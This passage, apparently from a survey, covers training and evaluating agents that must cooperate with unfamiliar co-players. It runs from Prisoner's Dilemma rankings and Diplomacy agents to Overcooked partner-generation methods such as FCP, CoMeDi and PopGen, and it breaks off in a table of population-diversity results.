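In a game of skill, one number describes a match, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A mixed-motive game needs two. These are the totals for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's total first:

| | Tit-for-tat | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
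| **Constant cooperator** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Constant defector** | 14, 9 | 50, 0 | 10, 10 |

If "beats" means scoring more than the co-player, the constant defector is the strongest policy. A player falls behind only by cooperating while the other defects, so a constant defector never finishes behind. Tit-for-tat never scores more than its co-player, because it defects only in reply to an earlier defection, yet two tit-for-tat players earn 60 between them, while two constant defectors earn 20. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) makes the related point that a policy can do well in a tournament without winning many of its matches.

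Average score doesn't give a fixed ranking either. In the earlier example with one co-player of each kind, the constant defector led by 24.7 to 23. A second tit-for-tat player in the pool puts tit-for-tat ahead by 24.75 to 22, although it adds no new behaviour and changes only the proportions. In any pool made up of these three policies, tit-for-tat has the higher average when

16 × share of tit-for-tat > 20 × share of constant cooperators + share of constant defectors

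The constant cooperator never wins a match, but its share has the largest effect on the ranking.

Larger pools have the same problem. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament with these payoffs, and tit-for-tat came first among 63 entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and an adaptive relative of it won 31%. After adding many newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which was hard to displace while the original entries were in the majority.

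An entry from a University of Southampton group won a 2004 anniversary tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which had 233 entries. According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), the winner relied on teamwork among entries rather than on reciprocity. Such a policy succeeds because its teammates are present, so its rank is weak evidence of how it would do among strangers.

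A designer could try to avoid choosing proportions by training for the worst case. This favors constant defection, which guarantees 10 points, over tit-for-tat, which guarantees 9. No policy can guarantee more than 10, but two agents trained this way earn only 10 each, while two tit-for-tat players would earn 30 each. Something similar happened to the agent that Villin and colleagues trained against the worst mixture.

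The worst case is also less realistic in a mixed-motive game. To hold tit-for-tat to 9, a co-player has to defect in every round, which earns it only 14. A co-player maximising its own score would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, earning 32 and leaving tit-for-tat with 27. The most harmful opponent is also the most self-interested one in a zero-sum game, but not here, so anyone designing a test has to specify which of the two to use.

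| Measure | Tit-for-tat | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with one co-player of each kind | 23 | 20 | 24.7 |
| Combined score with a copy of itself | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Guaranteed score | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Score when the co-player best-responds | 27 | 0 | 10 |

### Behaviour that no ranking rules out

Even the Prisoner's Dilemma allows an enormous number of policies. Consider deterministic policies that depend only on the co-player's past moves. Such a policy needs an opening move, a reply to each of the two possible first moves, a reply to each of the four possible pairs of moves, and so on. Over *n* rounds that makes 2^*n* − 1 situations with two options in each, so:

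number of policies = 2^(2^*n* − 1)

There are 128 policies for three rounds and about 2.1 billion for five. For ten rounds the number has 308 digits.

Go and StarCraft also have vast numbers of policies, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. In those games of skill, a population can ignore most policies below its current strength, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has no such ranking. For example, the constant cooperator never wins, but dropping it from the test pool would reverse the order of tit-for-tat and the constant defector. To decide which behaviours matter, a designer has to know who the agent will meet, and the rules of the game don't provide that information.

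The count exaggerates the variety that an agent has to prepare for. If the agent knew which deterministic policy it was facing, its best response would be a fixed sequence of moves ending in a defection. There are only four such sequences in a three-round game and 512 in a ten-round game. But it is hard to find out which one applies during the game, when a wrong guess may set off a punishment that lasts until the end.

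### Threats that nothing has triggered

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of acceptable policies, a rule for judging whether someone has deviated from them, and a policy for punishing deviations. As long as both players comply, neither sees how the other would respond to a violation.

Suppose a tester uses a co-player that always cooperates for three rounds. The agent under test then acts in only three of the seven possible situations. Of the 128 possible policies, 16 cooperate in all three rounds and so look the same, including the constant cooperator, tit-for-tat, and a policy that never forgives a defection. With five rounds, about 67 million policies would look the same. The tester can tell such policies apart only if the co-player defects, and even then each test game follows a single path through the possible histories.

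Training leaves similar gaps. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a game in which player 1 announces left, middle or right, and player 2 is rewarded for choosing a different direction. If player 1 always announces left during training, player 2 learns not to choose left. It gets no practice at answering "middle" or "right", and however it would answer them, it would still be playing a best response to the player it trained with.

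That example is a zero-sum game, where continued population training should close the gap. A poor reply to "middle" gives player 1 a reason to announce "middle", so a search for best responses will find the weakness. In a mixed-motive game, the same search can miss a threat. If a punishment works, defecting gains nothing, so a learner searching for better responses has little reason to keep triggering it. A population that has settled into cooperation may therefore give its members hardly any practice at punishing others or recovering from punishment.

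Agents can also punish behavior they were not meant to punish. Stastny and colleagues tested their tit-for-tat variant in a game where two players move around a grid collecting coins. Taking the shared coins together gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more than the other. The agent sometimes mistook a partner's attempts to even out the rewards for defection and punished the partner. Testing the agent with partners trained to follow the same criterion would not have revealed this.

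### Constant-sum games with more than two players

With more than two players, the guarantee can fail even when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. MacQueen and Wright construct a three-player game in which player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. A successful attack moves β points from the victim to the attacker.

In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other and their attacks cancel out. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would gain β from player 0 but lose β to player 2. If players 1 and 2 both switched, each would gain β and player 0 would lose 2β. Player 0's equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't protect it when the other two change their behaviour together.

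This makes it puzzling that self-play produced a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright suggest that good players use a part of the game that nearly splits into separate two-player contests. If *n* players' payoffs are within δ of such a split, and their policies are within γ of an equilibrium in each contest, then:

vulnerability ≤ (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ

They checked this in a three-player version of Leduc poker, using policies from many self-play runs. δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. On average, the bound was 2.5 times the largest loss they found when mixing policies from different runs. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on conventions. The poker result covers only co-players trained by the same kind of self-play, and the explanation remains a conjecture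 for full-size poker.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a fairly direct comparison, because people play it in both two-player and seven-player versions with almost the same rules. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" form that researchers mostly use, players can't talk. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is

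(own centres)² / Σ (each player's centres)²

These scores always add up to 1, so the seven-player game is constant-sum, but some players can still gain together at the expense of others. Suppose three players remain with equal numbers of centres, so each would score a third. If two of them split the other player's territory equally, each will score a half.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human data. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA was better than top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games against them after a correction for luck. It achieved this even though it wasn't close to an exact equilibrium, since an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of games.

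In each seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. An agent that does as well as its co-players scores about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games, and the "human-start" agent began by imitating people and then improved through self-play.

| Single agent | Six co-players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
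| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start | DORA | 3.2% |

These agents are hard to rank by strength. DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, while SearchBot did very badly among DORAs. DORA also did badly among copies from another run of its own algorithm. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run found its own equilibrium. An army can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly, and different populations may settle on different orders in the same situation.

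In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues kept the self-play but added a penalty for departing from human habits. The new agents, called Diplodocus, chose moves to maximise

expected reward − λ × distance from human play

where the distance is measured from a policy trained to imitate recorded human games. A large λ makes the agent imitate people, while a small one lets it pursue reward. During training, the method assumed that players had a range of λ values, some much closer to human habits than others. In actual games, the agent itself used a low value, so it planned for fairly human co-players while playing more strongly than they did.

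Starting from human play was not enough to score well. In games among a mixed group of programs, an agent that started by imitating human play and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. A program trained as a best response to the imitation policy scored 18%, perhaps because it had learned to rely on blunders that the imitation policy makes more often than people do.

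The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament in which one program played anonymously with six people in each game.

| Program | Average score in 50 games | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to imitation | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors were three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus was better than the strongest people or than the best-response program. There is clearer evidence that DORA's training, which had produced superhuman play with two players, produced no better than average results among six people.

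AlphaStar's training also penalised departures from human play, but mainly to help it explore a very large game. In Diplomacy, the agent uses human records to learn which conventions its co-players are likely to follow. This fix therefore depends on having records of the co-players, or of others who share their habits.

### Equilibria with a shared signal

Theorists have extended PSRO to games with any number of players and any payoffs by changing the kind of equilibrium it looks for. At a road junction, drivers do best if one goes and the other waits, but they can't arrange this by randomising separately. In an example from *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, when both drivers randomise in equilibrium, they both wait 83% of the time and crash almost 1% of the time. A traffic light solves the problem by signalling one driver to go and the other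 to wait.

A coarse correlated equilibrium formalises this idea. A mediator draws a combination of policies, one for each player, from a probability distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative policy *x*,

average payoff from following the mediator ≥ average payoff from playing *x* while the others follow the mediator

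In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must be willing to commit to following their instructions before seeing them. In a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter, they must also be willing to follow their instructions after seeing them. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions.

The extended algorithm, joint PSRO, works like ordinary PSRO but computes a coarse correlated equilibrium of the table, which is a distribution over combinations of policies rather than a separate mixture for each player. Each player then trains a best response to the other players' part of that distribution. When no player can improve, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the whole game. The paper proves that the algorithm eventually reaches this point, although it could take exponentially long.

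Liu, Marris and colleagues made the method practical for larger games by storing all the policies in one neural network, so that new policies can reuse skills such as movement and memory. They trained two players to control the front and rear legs of a simulated cheetah. The rear-leg player first learned to lift a clumsy partner off the ground, and later to run with a competent one. A final policy could identify which kind of partner it had and adapt. All the partners in this demonstration came from the population it had trained with.

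These equilibria leave two problems open for agents that did not train together. One is that the agents have no shared signal. If a mediator in the concert game tosses a fair coin and sends both players to the same concert, they average 3 and 1.5. If each player tosses its own coin instead, they end up together half the time and average 1.5 and 0.75. Those independent choices are also not an equilibrium, because player 1 would do better by always choosing Bach. MacQueen and Wright note that during training, agents can coordinate through their shared history of play, without an explicit mediator. A new co-player doesn't have that history.

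The players must also agree on a distribution before a mediator can draw from it. The joint PSRO paper proposes a rule that always selects a single distribution, the one that spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. In the matching game, this rule gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, so the players match only half the time. A variant selects the distribution that players have the strongest incentive to follow. It puts half the probability on "both A" and half on "both B", which earns the full reward but requires a signal that both players can see. With either rule, separate developers would have to adopt the same one and apply it to the same description of the game.

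An implementation detail can also act as a hidden convention. Joint PSRO originally reached the best possible total payoff in Trade Comm, a common-payoff game in which two players exchange messages to agree on a trade, but it didn't when Liu, Marris and colleagues repeated the experiment. The original software always picked the first action on the list when several were equally good, which let the players coordinate without having to learn how. With ties broken at random, the method still converged to an equilibrium, but not to the best one.

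## Training partners for cooperative games

An agent that can't know which convention a stranger follows can still learn several and work out during the game which one applies. Most methods for common-payoff games train for this in two stages. The first stage builds a set of partners. The second freezes them and trains one agent, the cooperator, to do well with all of them. With *K* partners, the cooperator learns the policy that maximises

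average score = (1/*K*) × Σ (score with partner *k*)

Suppose the matching game lasts ten rounds and the set contains one partner who always plays A and one who always plays B. A cooperator that always plays A averages 5, while one that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner averages 9.5. If the set had nine A partners and one B partner, always playing A would average 9, and starting with A and then copying would average 9.9. The gain from adapting would fall from 4.5 to 0.9, leaving a weaker training signal for learning to adapt.

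Freezing the partners keeps them different from one another. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that when all the members of a population learn together in a common-payoff game, they tend to end up playing the same way. The drawback of freezing is that the partners never adapt to the cooperator, whereas a person might after a few games.

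### Overcooked

The usual test is Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use it to study coordination with strangers. Two cooks move around a grid, put three onions (or tomatoes) in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery typically earns the team 20 points.

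Most studies use the same five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose differently. Counter Circuit has the same choice, plus a faster method in which one cook passes ingredients across the middle counter. Forced Coordination puts the cooks in separate rooms, so one has to hand everything to the other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to a different part of the job. Cramped Room has little space to move.

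### Independent runs and half-trained partners

Strouse and colleagues used a simple method to create partners. They trained 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed, and kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. Agents trained with different seeds learn different conventions, and the earlier versions add lower levels of skill without extra training. The cooperator then trained with all 96. They call this method fictitious co-play (FCP), after fictitious play, which also keeps old versions of agents.

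The earlier versions turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game, across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Cooperator trained with all versions | Cooperator trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The first row is the best evidence, because the other two test sets contain the same kinds of agent as the training set. Varying the partners' neural networks as well raised the score with the human imitation from 4.7 to 7.0 when the earlier versions were absent, but made no difference when they were present.

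Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play or with an imitation of human play (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, although its lead over the agent trained with the human imitation was narrow (p = 0.047). Like the people, the FCP agent used the two cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

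This was an impressive result for a method that uses no human data, but it doesn't show that human data is of little use. The model that imitated human play learned from half of a dataset with only five games per kitchen, and a better model might have produced a stronger rival.

FCP relies on chance to find different conventions. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, show how this can fail in a game where two players have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five sets of four self-play agents. On average, a set covered 2.8 of the four landmarks, close to the 2.7 expected if each agent picked a landmark at random. In one set, all four agents settled on the same landmark.

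More self-play runs find more conventions, but finding rare ones can take many runs. If self-play finds a particular convention in 5% of runs, 32 independent runs will miss it 19% of the time. In Overcooked, FCP's score when paired with the human imitation rose from 8.4 soups when trained with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off at 10.8 with 128. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large set of training partners.

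### Rewarding partners for acting differently

A designer can instead reward partners for being different. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) do this in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Each partner plays with a copy of itself and maximises

task reward + α × entropy of the population's average policy

where entropy measures how unpredictable an action is, and α sets how much this matters. If most partners go left in some situation, a partner that goes right makes the average policy less predictable and earns a bonus.

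The bonus rises with both disagreement between partners and randomness within each partner, and the formula doesn't separate the two. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy is an even split, with an entropy of one bit. Two partners who each choose by coin toss have the same average policy and get the same bonus, although they have no conventions for an agent to learn. In a video of their trained population, Zhao and colleagues point out one cook that puts an onion in a random spot and another that behaves in a "highly unexpected way".

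Their second change concerns the average in the cooperator's objective. A cooperator can raise its average by getting even better with easy partners while neglecting hard ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners from 1 (highest score with the cooperator) to *K* (lowest), and choose each one with probability

rank^β / Σ rank^β

With four partners and β = 1, the cooperator plays 10% of its games with the easiest partner and 40% with the hardest. With a very large β, it would train almost entirely with the hardest partner, which approximates maximising the minimum score. But the ranking uses raw scores, so a partner with whom no one could do well gets the most practice time. Ranking by regret would avoid this but require knowing the best possible score with each partner.

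Partners who act differently can still call for the same response. In Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, two pairs of cooks divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A measure based on actions treats the pairs as different, even though a cook from one could join the other without any loss in performance.

### Partners that need different responses

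In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call such differences superficial. Two partners differ only superficially if the best response to one works just as well with the other. Their method trains each partner together with its own best response and measures variety by how badly each best response works with the other partners.

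Let *S*(*i*, *j*) be the score when partner *i* plays with the best response to partner *j*. The method maximises

Σ *S*(*i*, *i*) + Σ [2*S*(*i*, *i*) − *S*(*i*, *j*) − *S*(*j*, *i*)]

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different partners. In the matching game, a set with one A partner and one B partner scores 2 + 4 = 6. A set with two A partners scores only 2, however different they might look in a richer version of the game. This pushes training towards a set that requires many different best responses, an aim that *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* later made explicit.

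Rahman and colleagues tested the method in three small games, including one in which two players have to meet in a corner of a grid. Learners trained with the method's partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than learners whose partners had been trained to differ in their actions or routes. The restriction to near-optimal teammates matters because the first sum penalises partners that score poorly even with their own best response, so the method tends to exclude the unskilled partners that helped FCP most.

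### Sabotage and mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time. It trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partner it works with best, because a new partner that plays well with an earlier one adds little to the set.

A partner can also score badly by refusing to cooperate. In Overcooked, a cook might begin by putting a plate in an odd place, where a copy of itself would pick it up. If the plate stays there, the cook has a different partner and can ruin the game. Sarkar and colleagues call this opening signal a handshake. It has almost no effect on the self-play score, and it lets two partners with practically the same convention appear incompatible. A cooperator learns little from such a partner, since few people would play this way. Rahman and colleagues' formula creates a similar incentive, because it also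 rewards low scores when a partner is paired with a response meant for a different partner.

CoMeDi counters this with a third kind of training game, called mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the new partner's game mixes moves from play with a copy of itself and play with the earlier partner. The game then continues as ordinary self-play without any signal that it has switched, and only rewards from this second part count. The plate may therefore still be lying there when the partner's own reward depends on cooking well. The new partner maximises

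score with itself − α × score with the most compatible earlier partner + β × mixed-play score

where α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the effect of β in Balance Beam, a game in which two players stand on a line with five positions and must move at every step. They earn the most, up to a total of 2, by landing on the same position. A player who steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table describes the second partner in a set of two.

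| β | Score with itself | Score with first partner | Games with first partner in which someone steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the second partner sometimes jumped off the line to spoil the game. With β = 0.5, it played perfectly with itself and used a different convention from the first partner. With β = 1, it played perfectly with the first partner in 24% of games, so the two conventions had begun to overlap. The designer has to find a suitable β for each game.

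In Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained a cooperator on them. They also changed the second stage, so that the cooperator played with itself and learned to imitate recordings of each convention instead of playing with the partners directly. They then tested it with 25 people on the Coordination Ring layout.

| Agent | Average dishes served with a person |
|---|---|
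| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Trained on partners that act differently | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

People paired with an expert human player averaged 3.25, slightly less than with CoMeDi (p = 0.045). But most participants didn't need an unusual convention. Twenty of the 25 spent more time in the first convention, which came from plain self-play, than in any other, and three of the eight conventions were never the best match for what people did. No one followed a single convention throughout. CoMeDi may therefore outperform self-play largely because it copes better when people depart from a familiar convention.

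### Failures that an average conceals

All these studies report average scores, which can hide rare but serious failures. To catch such failures, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* adapts unit tests from software engineering, each of which checks one difficult case. The researchers wrote ten kinds of test for Overcooked, each with several starting positions, and gave an agent 50 attempts at each.

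Five of the tests put the kitchen in an unusual state. For example, a finished soup is left on a counter, and the agent should pick it up and deliver it. Three involve a partner whose behaviour is obvious at once, such as one who is carrying a soup while the agent blocks the way. In the last two, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

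None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. When agents started their training games from positions reached in human games, their test scores rose, but their average score with a set of 20 validation partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at that average would have dropped a change that made the agents more robust.

Training with 20 imitations of human play instead of one improved both measures, but training with 20 varied planning programs instead of one, each with hand-picked settings, usually made no difference or made results worse. The researchers found this surprising. They suspect that the programs were so varied that learning became too hard, but they didn't settle the cause.

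The two tests meant to require memory don't measure memory alone, because a planning program with no real memory scored 75% on them, higher than any of the trained agents. The tests also depend on people to think of difficult cases. The researchers looked for more cases by playing with trained agents themselves. An automatic search would be hard to design, because a program that could choose any partner behaviour that made the agent fail could have the partner block the delivery counter for the whole game.

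### Varying the kitchen

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (April 2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues proposed varying the environment instead of the partner. They trained a single agent by self-play in a huge variety of automatically generated kitchens. An agent trained in one fixed kitchen can memorise a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left, but an agent that gets a new kitchen every time has to learn what the task requires, and perhaps general habits like keeping out of the other cook's way.

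Agents trained in one kitchen with FCP scored 0 on 100 new kitchens. So did those trained with E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions. The cross-environment agent could work with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens. It also did better than the FCP and E3T agents with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, although it, unlike them, had not trained there.

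Results with people were more mixed. In a study with 80 participants, the cross-environment agent scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T. But participants rated it higher than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent may have lost points by adapting to people who were playing badly. Which agent is the better partner depends on whether the designer cares more about the score or the person's experience.

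Varying the environment doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a foraging game with two goals, where both players have to reach the same goal and stay there. Cross-environment agents handled new goal positions well with their training partner, but their scores dropped with unfamiliar partners. Changing the map doesn't determine which of two equally good goals to pick, so separate training runs can still adopt different rules for choosing between them.

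Their own method combines both kinds of variety. It trains six self-play agents across many kitchens, keeps early, middle and late versions of each, and then trains a cooperator with all these versions, again across many kitchens. The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's next action. In the foraging game, it scored about twice as much as the cross-environment agent when both the partner and the goals were new.

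In a study with 73 people in two of the standard Overcooked kitchens, the combined method scored higher than FCP, maximum-entropy training, CoMeDi and the cross-environment agent, even though the first three had trained in those kitchens and it had not. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained and could be expected to help fill it. With a less trained partner, it tended to finish filling another pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

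The partners used to get this result weren't unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues scored each method's set by how differently its partners act in the same situation, with a higher score meaning more variety.

| Partner set | Average difference over five kitchens | Smallest difference between two partners in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.336 | 0.005 |
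| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

The combined method had the lowest average diversity and the best results with people. It also varied the kitchens and learned to predict, so this doesn't show that variety is harmful. But the last column shows a weakness of average diversity as a target, since two of the maximum-entropy partners were nearly identical in one kitchen.

*On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against judging a set of training partners by its behavioural diversity. Cooperators trained on the most behaviourally diverse set of Overcooked partners in the comparison coordinated worse with strangers. Several other measures of diversity also predicted performance poorly. A set seemed to help when cooperators learned from it to infer what their partner was doing.

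### Partners written by a language model

Chirra and colleagues had language models write the Overcooked agent itself, whereas Teiletche and colleagues use one to write the training partners. Their system, PopGen, gives a language model a description of the game and prompts it for many styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot. The model then selects the best of its suggestions and writes each as a short program. A second model watches the program play and checks whether its behaviour fits the description. If it doesn't, a third model suggests corrections and the first writes the program again.

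This makes it easy to ask for differences that people would recognise, but the programs don't always behave as described. On average, the judge accepted 66% of their games. When the language model instead wrote a reward function for each style and reinforcement learning produced the partner, the judge accepted only 43%.

Teiletche and colleagues trained cooperators in four games and tested them with four scripted partners per game that were not used in training. These included one that always heads for the farthest landmark and one that hunts only stags. The table gives each cooperator's score with the partner it did worst with, averaged over five training runs, and the standard deviation between runs. Scores aren't comparable across games.

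| Game | PopGen | CoMeDi | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous: meet at one of four landmarks | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Foraging: collect food that may need two players | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Predator-prey: catch rabbits alone or stags together | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 1.07 ± 0.14 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

PopGen has the highest average in every row, but its lead is clear only in predator-prey. In Overcooked, the spread across its five runs is larger than the average, so at least one run must have scored no more than about 11 with its worst partner. PopGen therefore doesn't reliably beat CoMeDi's 11.2. The separate scores for the four scripted cooks show where it does better.

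| Scripted cook | PopGen | CoMeDi | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fetches onions and loads the pot | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 150 |
| Waits at the pot and serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |

PopGen averages 121 over these cooks, compared with 86 for CoMeDi. Most of PopGen's score comes from the third cook. Without that cook, the averages would be 47 for PopGen and 88 for CoMeDi, so dropping one co-player reverses the ranking, as it did with the Prisoner's Dilemma players earlier.

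The test may also favour PopGen. The language model never saw the scripted partners, but the researchers' example of a generated style, an "onion-to-pot master", closely resembles the first scripted cook. A person and a language model asked to list kitchen roles will probably produce similar lists.

FCP's score of zero is weak evidence of how FCP performs at full size. Teiletche and colleagues used four self-play runs with three versions of each, compared with the original 32 runs, and trained the Overcooked cooperator for 4 million steps instead of a billion. None of their 20 self-play agents had learned to deliver soup regularly, so the cooperators trained with partners that did half the job poorly. PopGen's programs can cover every role without this training, which is an advantage when computation is limited.

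Within PopGen, more variety did help. Teiletche and colleagues always trained Overcooked cooperators with eight partners, but used duplicates to vary the number of distinct styles. With one or two styles, every cooperator failed completely with at least one scripted cook. With three or more, the average worst-case score rose to as much as 39. They didn't test the cooperators with people, and say that a human study is still needed.

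### What a shared reward makes easier

All these methods benefit from the players' shared goal. A partner may be clumsy, stubborn or used to another convention, but it never gains when the team does badly. The partner sets therefore include little refusal to work, bluffing or exploitation, apart from the sabotage that training sometimes produces by accident. The cooperator can treat a strange move as a mistake or an unfamiliar habit, and can usually respond safely by taking over the neglected work. That response fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who keeps cooperating with a constant defector earns nothing.

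Designers also have good reasons to leave hostile partners out of training. Rahman and colleagues assume that the agent will meet only teammates with whom some policy can achieve a reasonable score, because people seldom deploy a teammate that no one can work with. This assumption is much harder to justify when an uncooperative agent can profit at its partner's expense.

CoMeDi uses mixed-play to remove agents that recognise their own copies by a handshake, help them, and sabotage everyone else. This is right for Overcooked, where such an agent is useless as a training partner. In a mixed-motive game, however, an agent can win by favouring its own kind, as the Southampton entry did in the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. A set of co-players for such a game should therefore include agents that do this.

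## Building varied co-players for mixed-motive games

The simplest way to get varied co-players is to train more agents together and hope they turn out differently. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tried this with a single learning algorithm in four games, including one common-payoff game, Overcooked. They trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents, and also of 16 in a grid version of Capture the Flag.

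The mixed-motive game was HarvestPatch, in which six players earn a point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step if at least three others remain in its patch, but only a 0.1% chance if one remains, and an empty patch never regrows. Everyone does better in the long run if all players limit how much they eat, but a player who takes the last apple in a patch gets a point immediately.

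In the fourth game, Traffic Navigation, eight players earn a point each time they reach a destination and lose one each time they collide. McKee and colleagues class it as a coordination game, since the players mainly need to avoid each other.

### A measure based on actions

A table of wins can show how varied a population is only if the game has winners. McKee and colleagues therefore introduced expected action variation, which works in any game. It puts all the members of a population in the same situations, samples their choices many times, and compares the members in pairs:

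expected action variation = average over pairs and situations of ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

Here *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the probabilities that the two agents take action *a*, and the sum covers all actions. The published pseudocode omits the ½, but without it the measure would range from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1 as described.

Suppose one apple remains in a patch. One agent eats it with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and each waits otherwise. The probabilities differ by 0.6 for each of the two actions, so the pair scores ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If both agents always walk forward in a second situation, the pair scores 0 there and averages 0.3 across the two situations.

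McKee and colleagues describe the measure as the chance that two randomly chosen members will choose different actions in the same situation. This description is exact only for agents that don't randomise. Two agents that both choose by tossing a coin will differ half the time but score 0. This is an advantage over the entropy bonus used in Overcooked, which rewards randomness as if it were variety. But the new measure still counts every difference in action equally, so walking round an obstacle on the left instead of the right adds as much as leaving the last apple instead of eating it.

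### Larger populations in four games

| Game | Measure | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Variation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | – |
| | Reward | 191.6 | 190.5 | 186.7 | 184.2 | – |
| Traffic Navigation | Variation | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – |
| | Reward | 56.8 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 58.8 | – |
| Overcooked | Variation | 0 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.54 | – |
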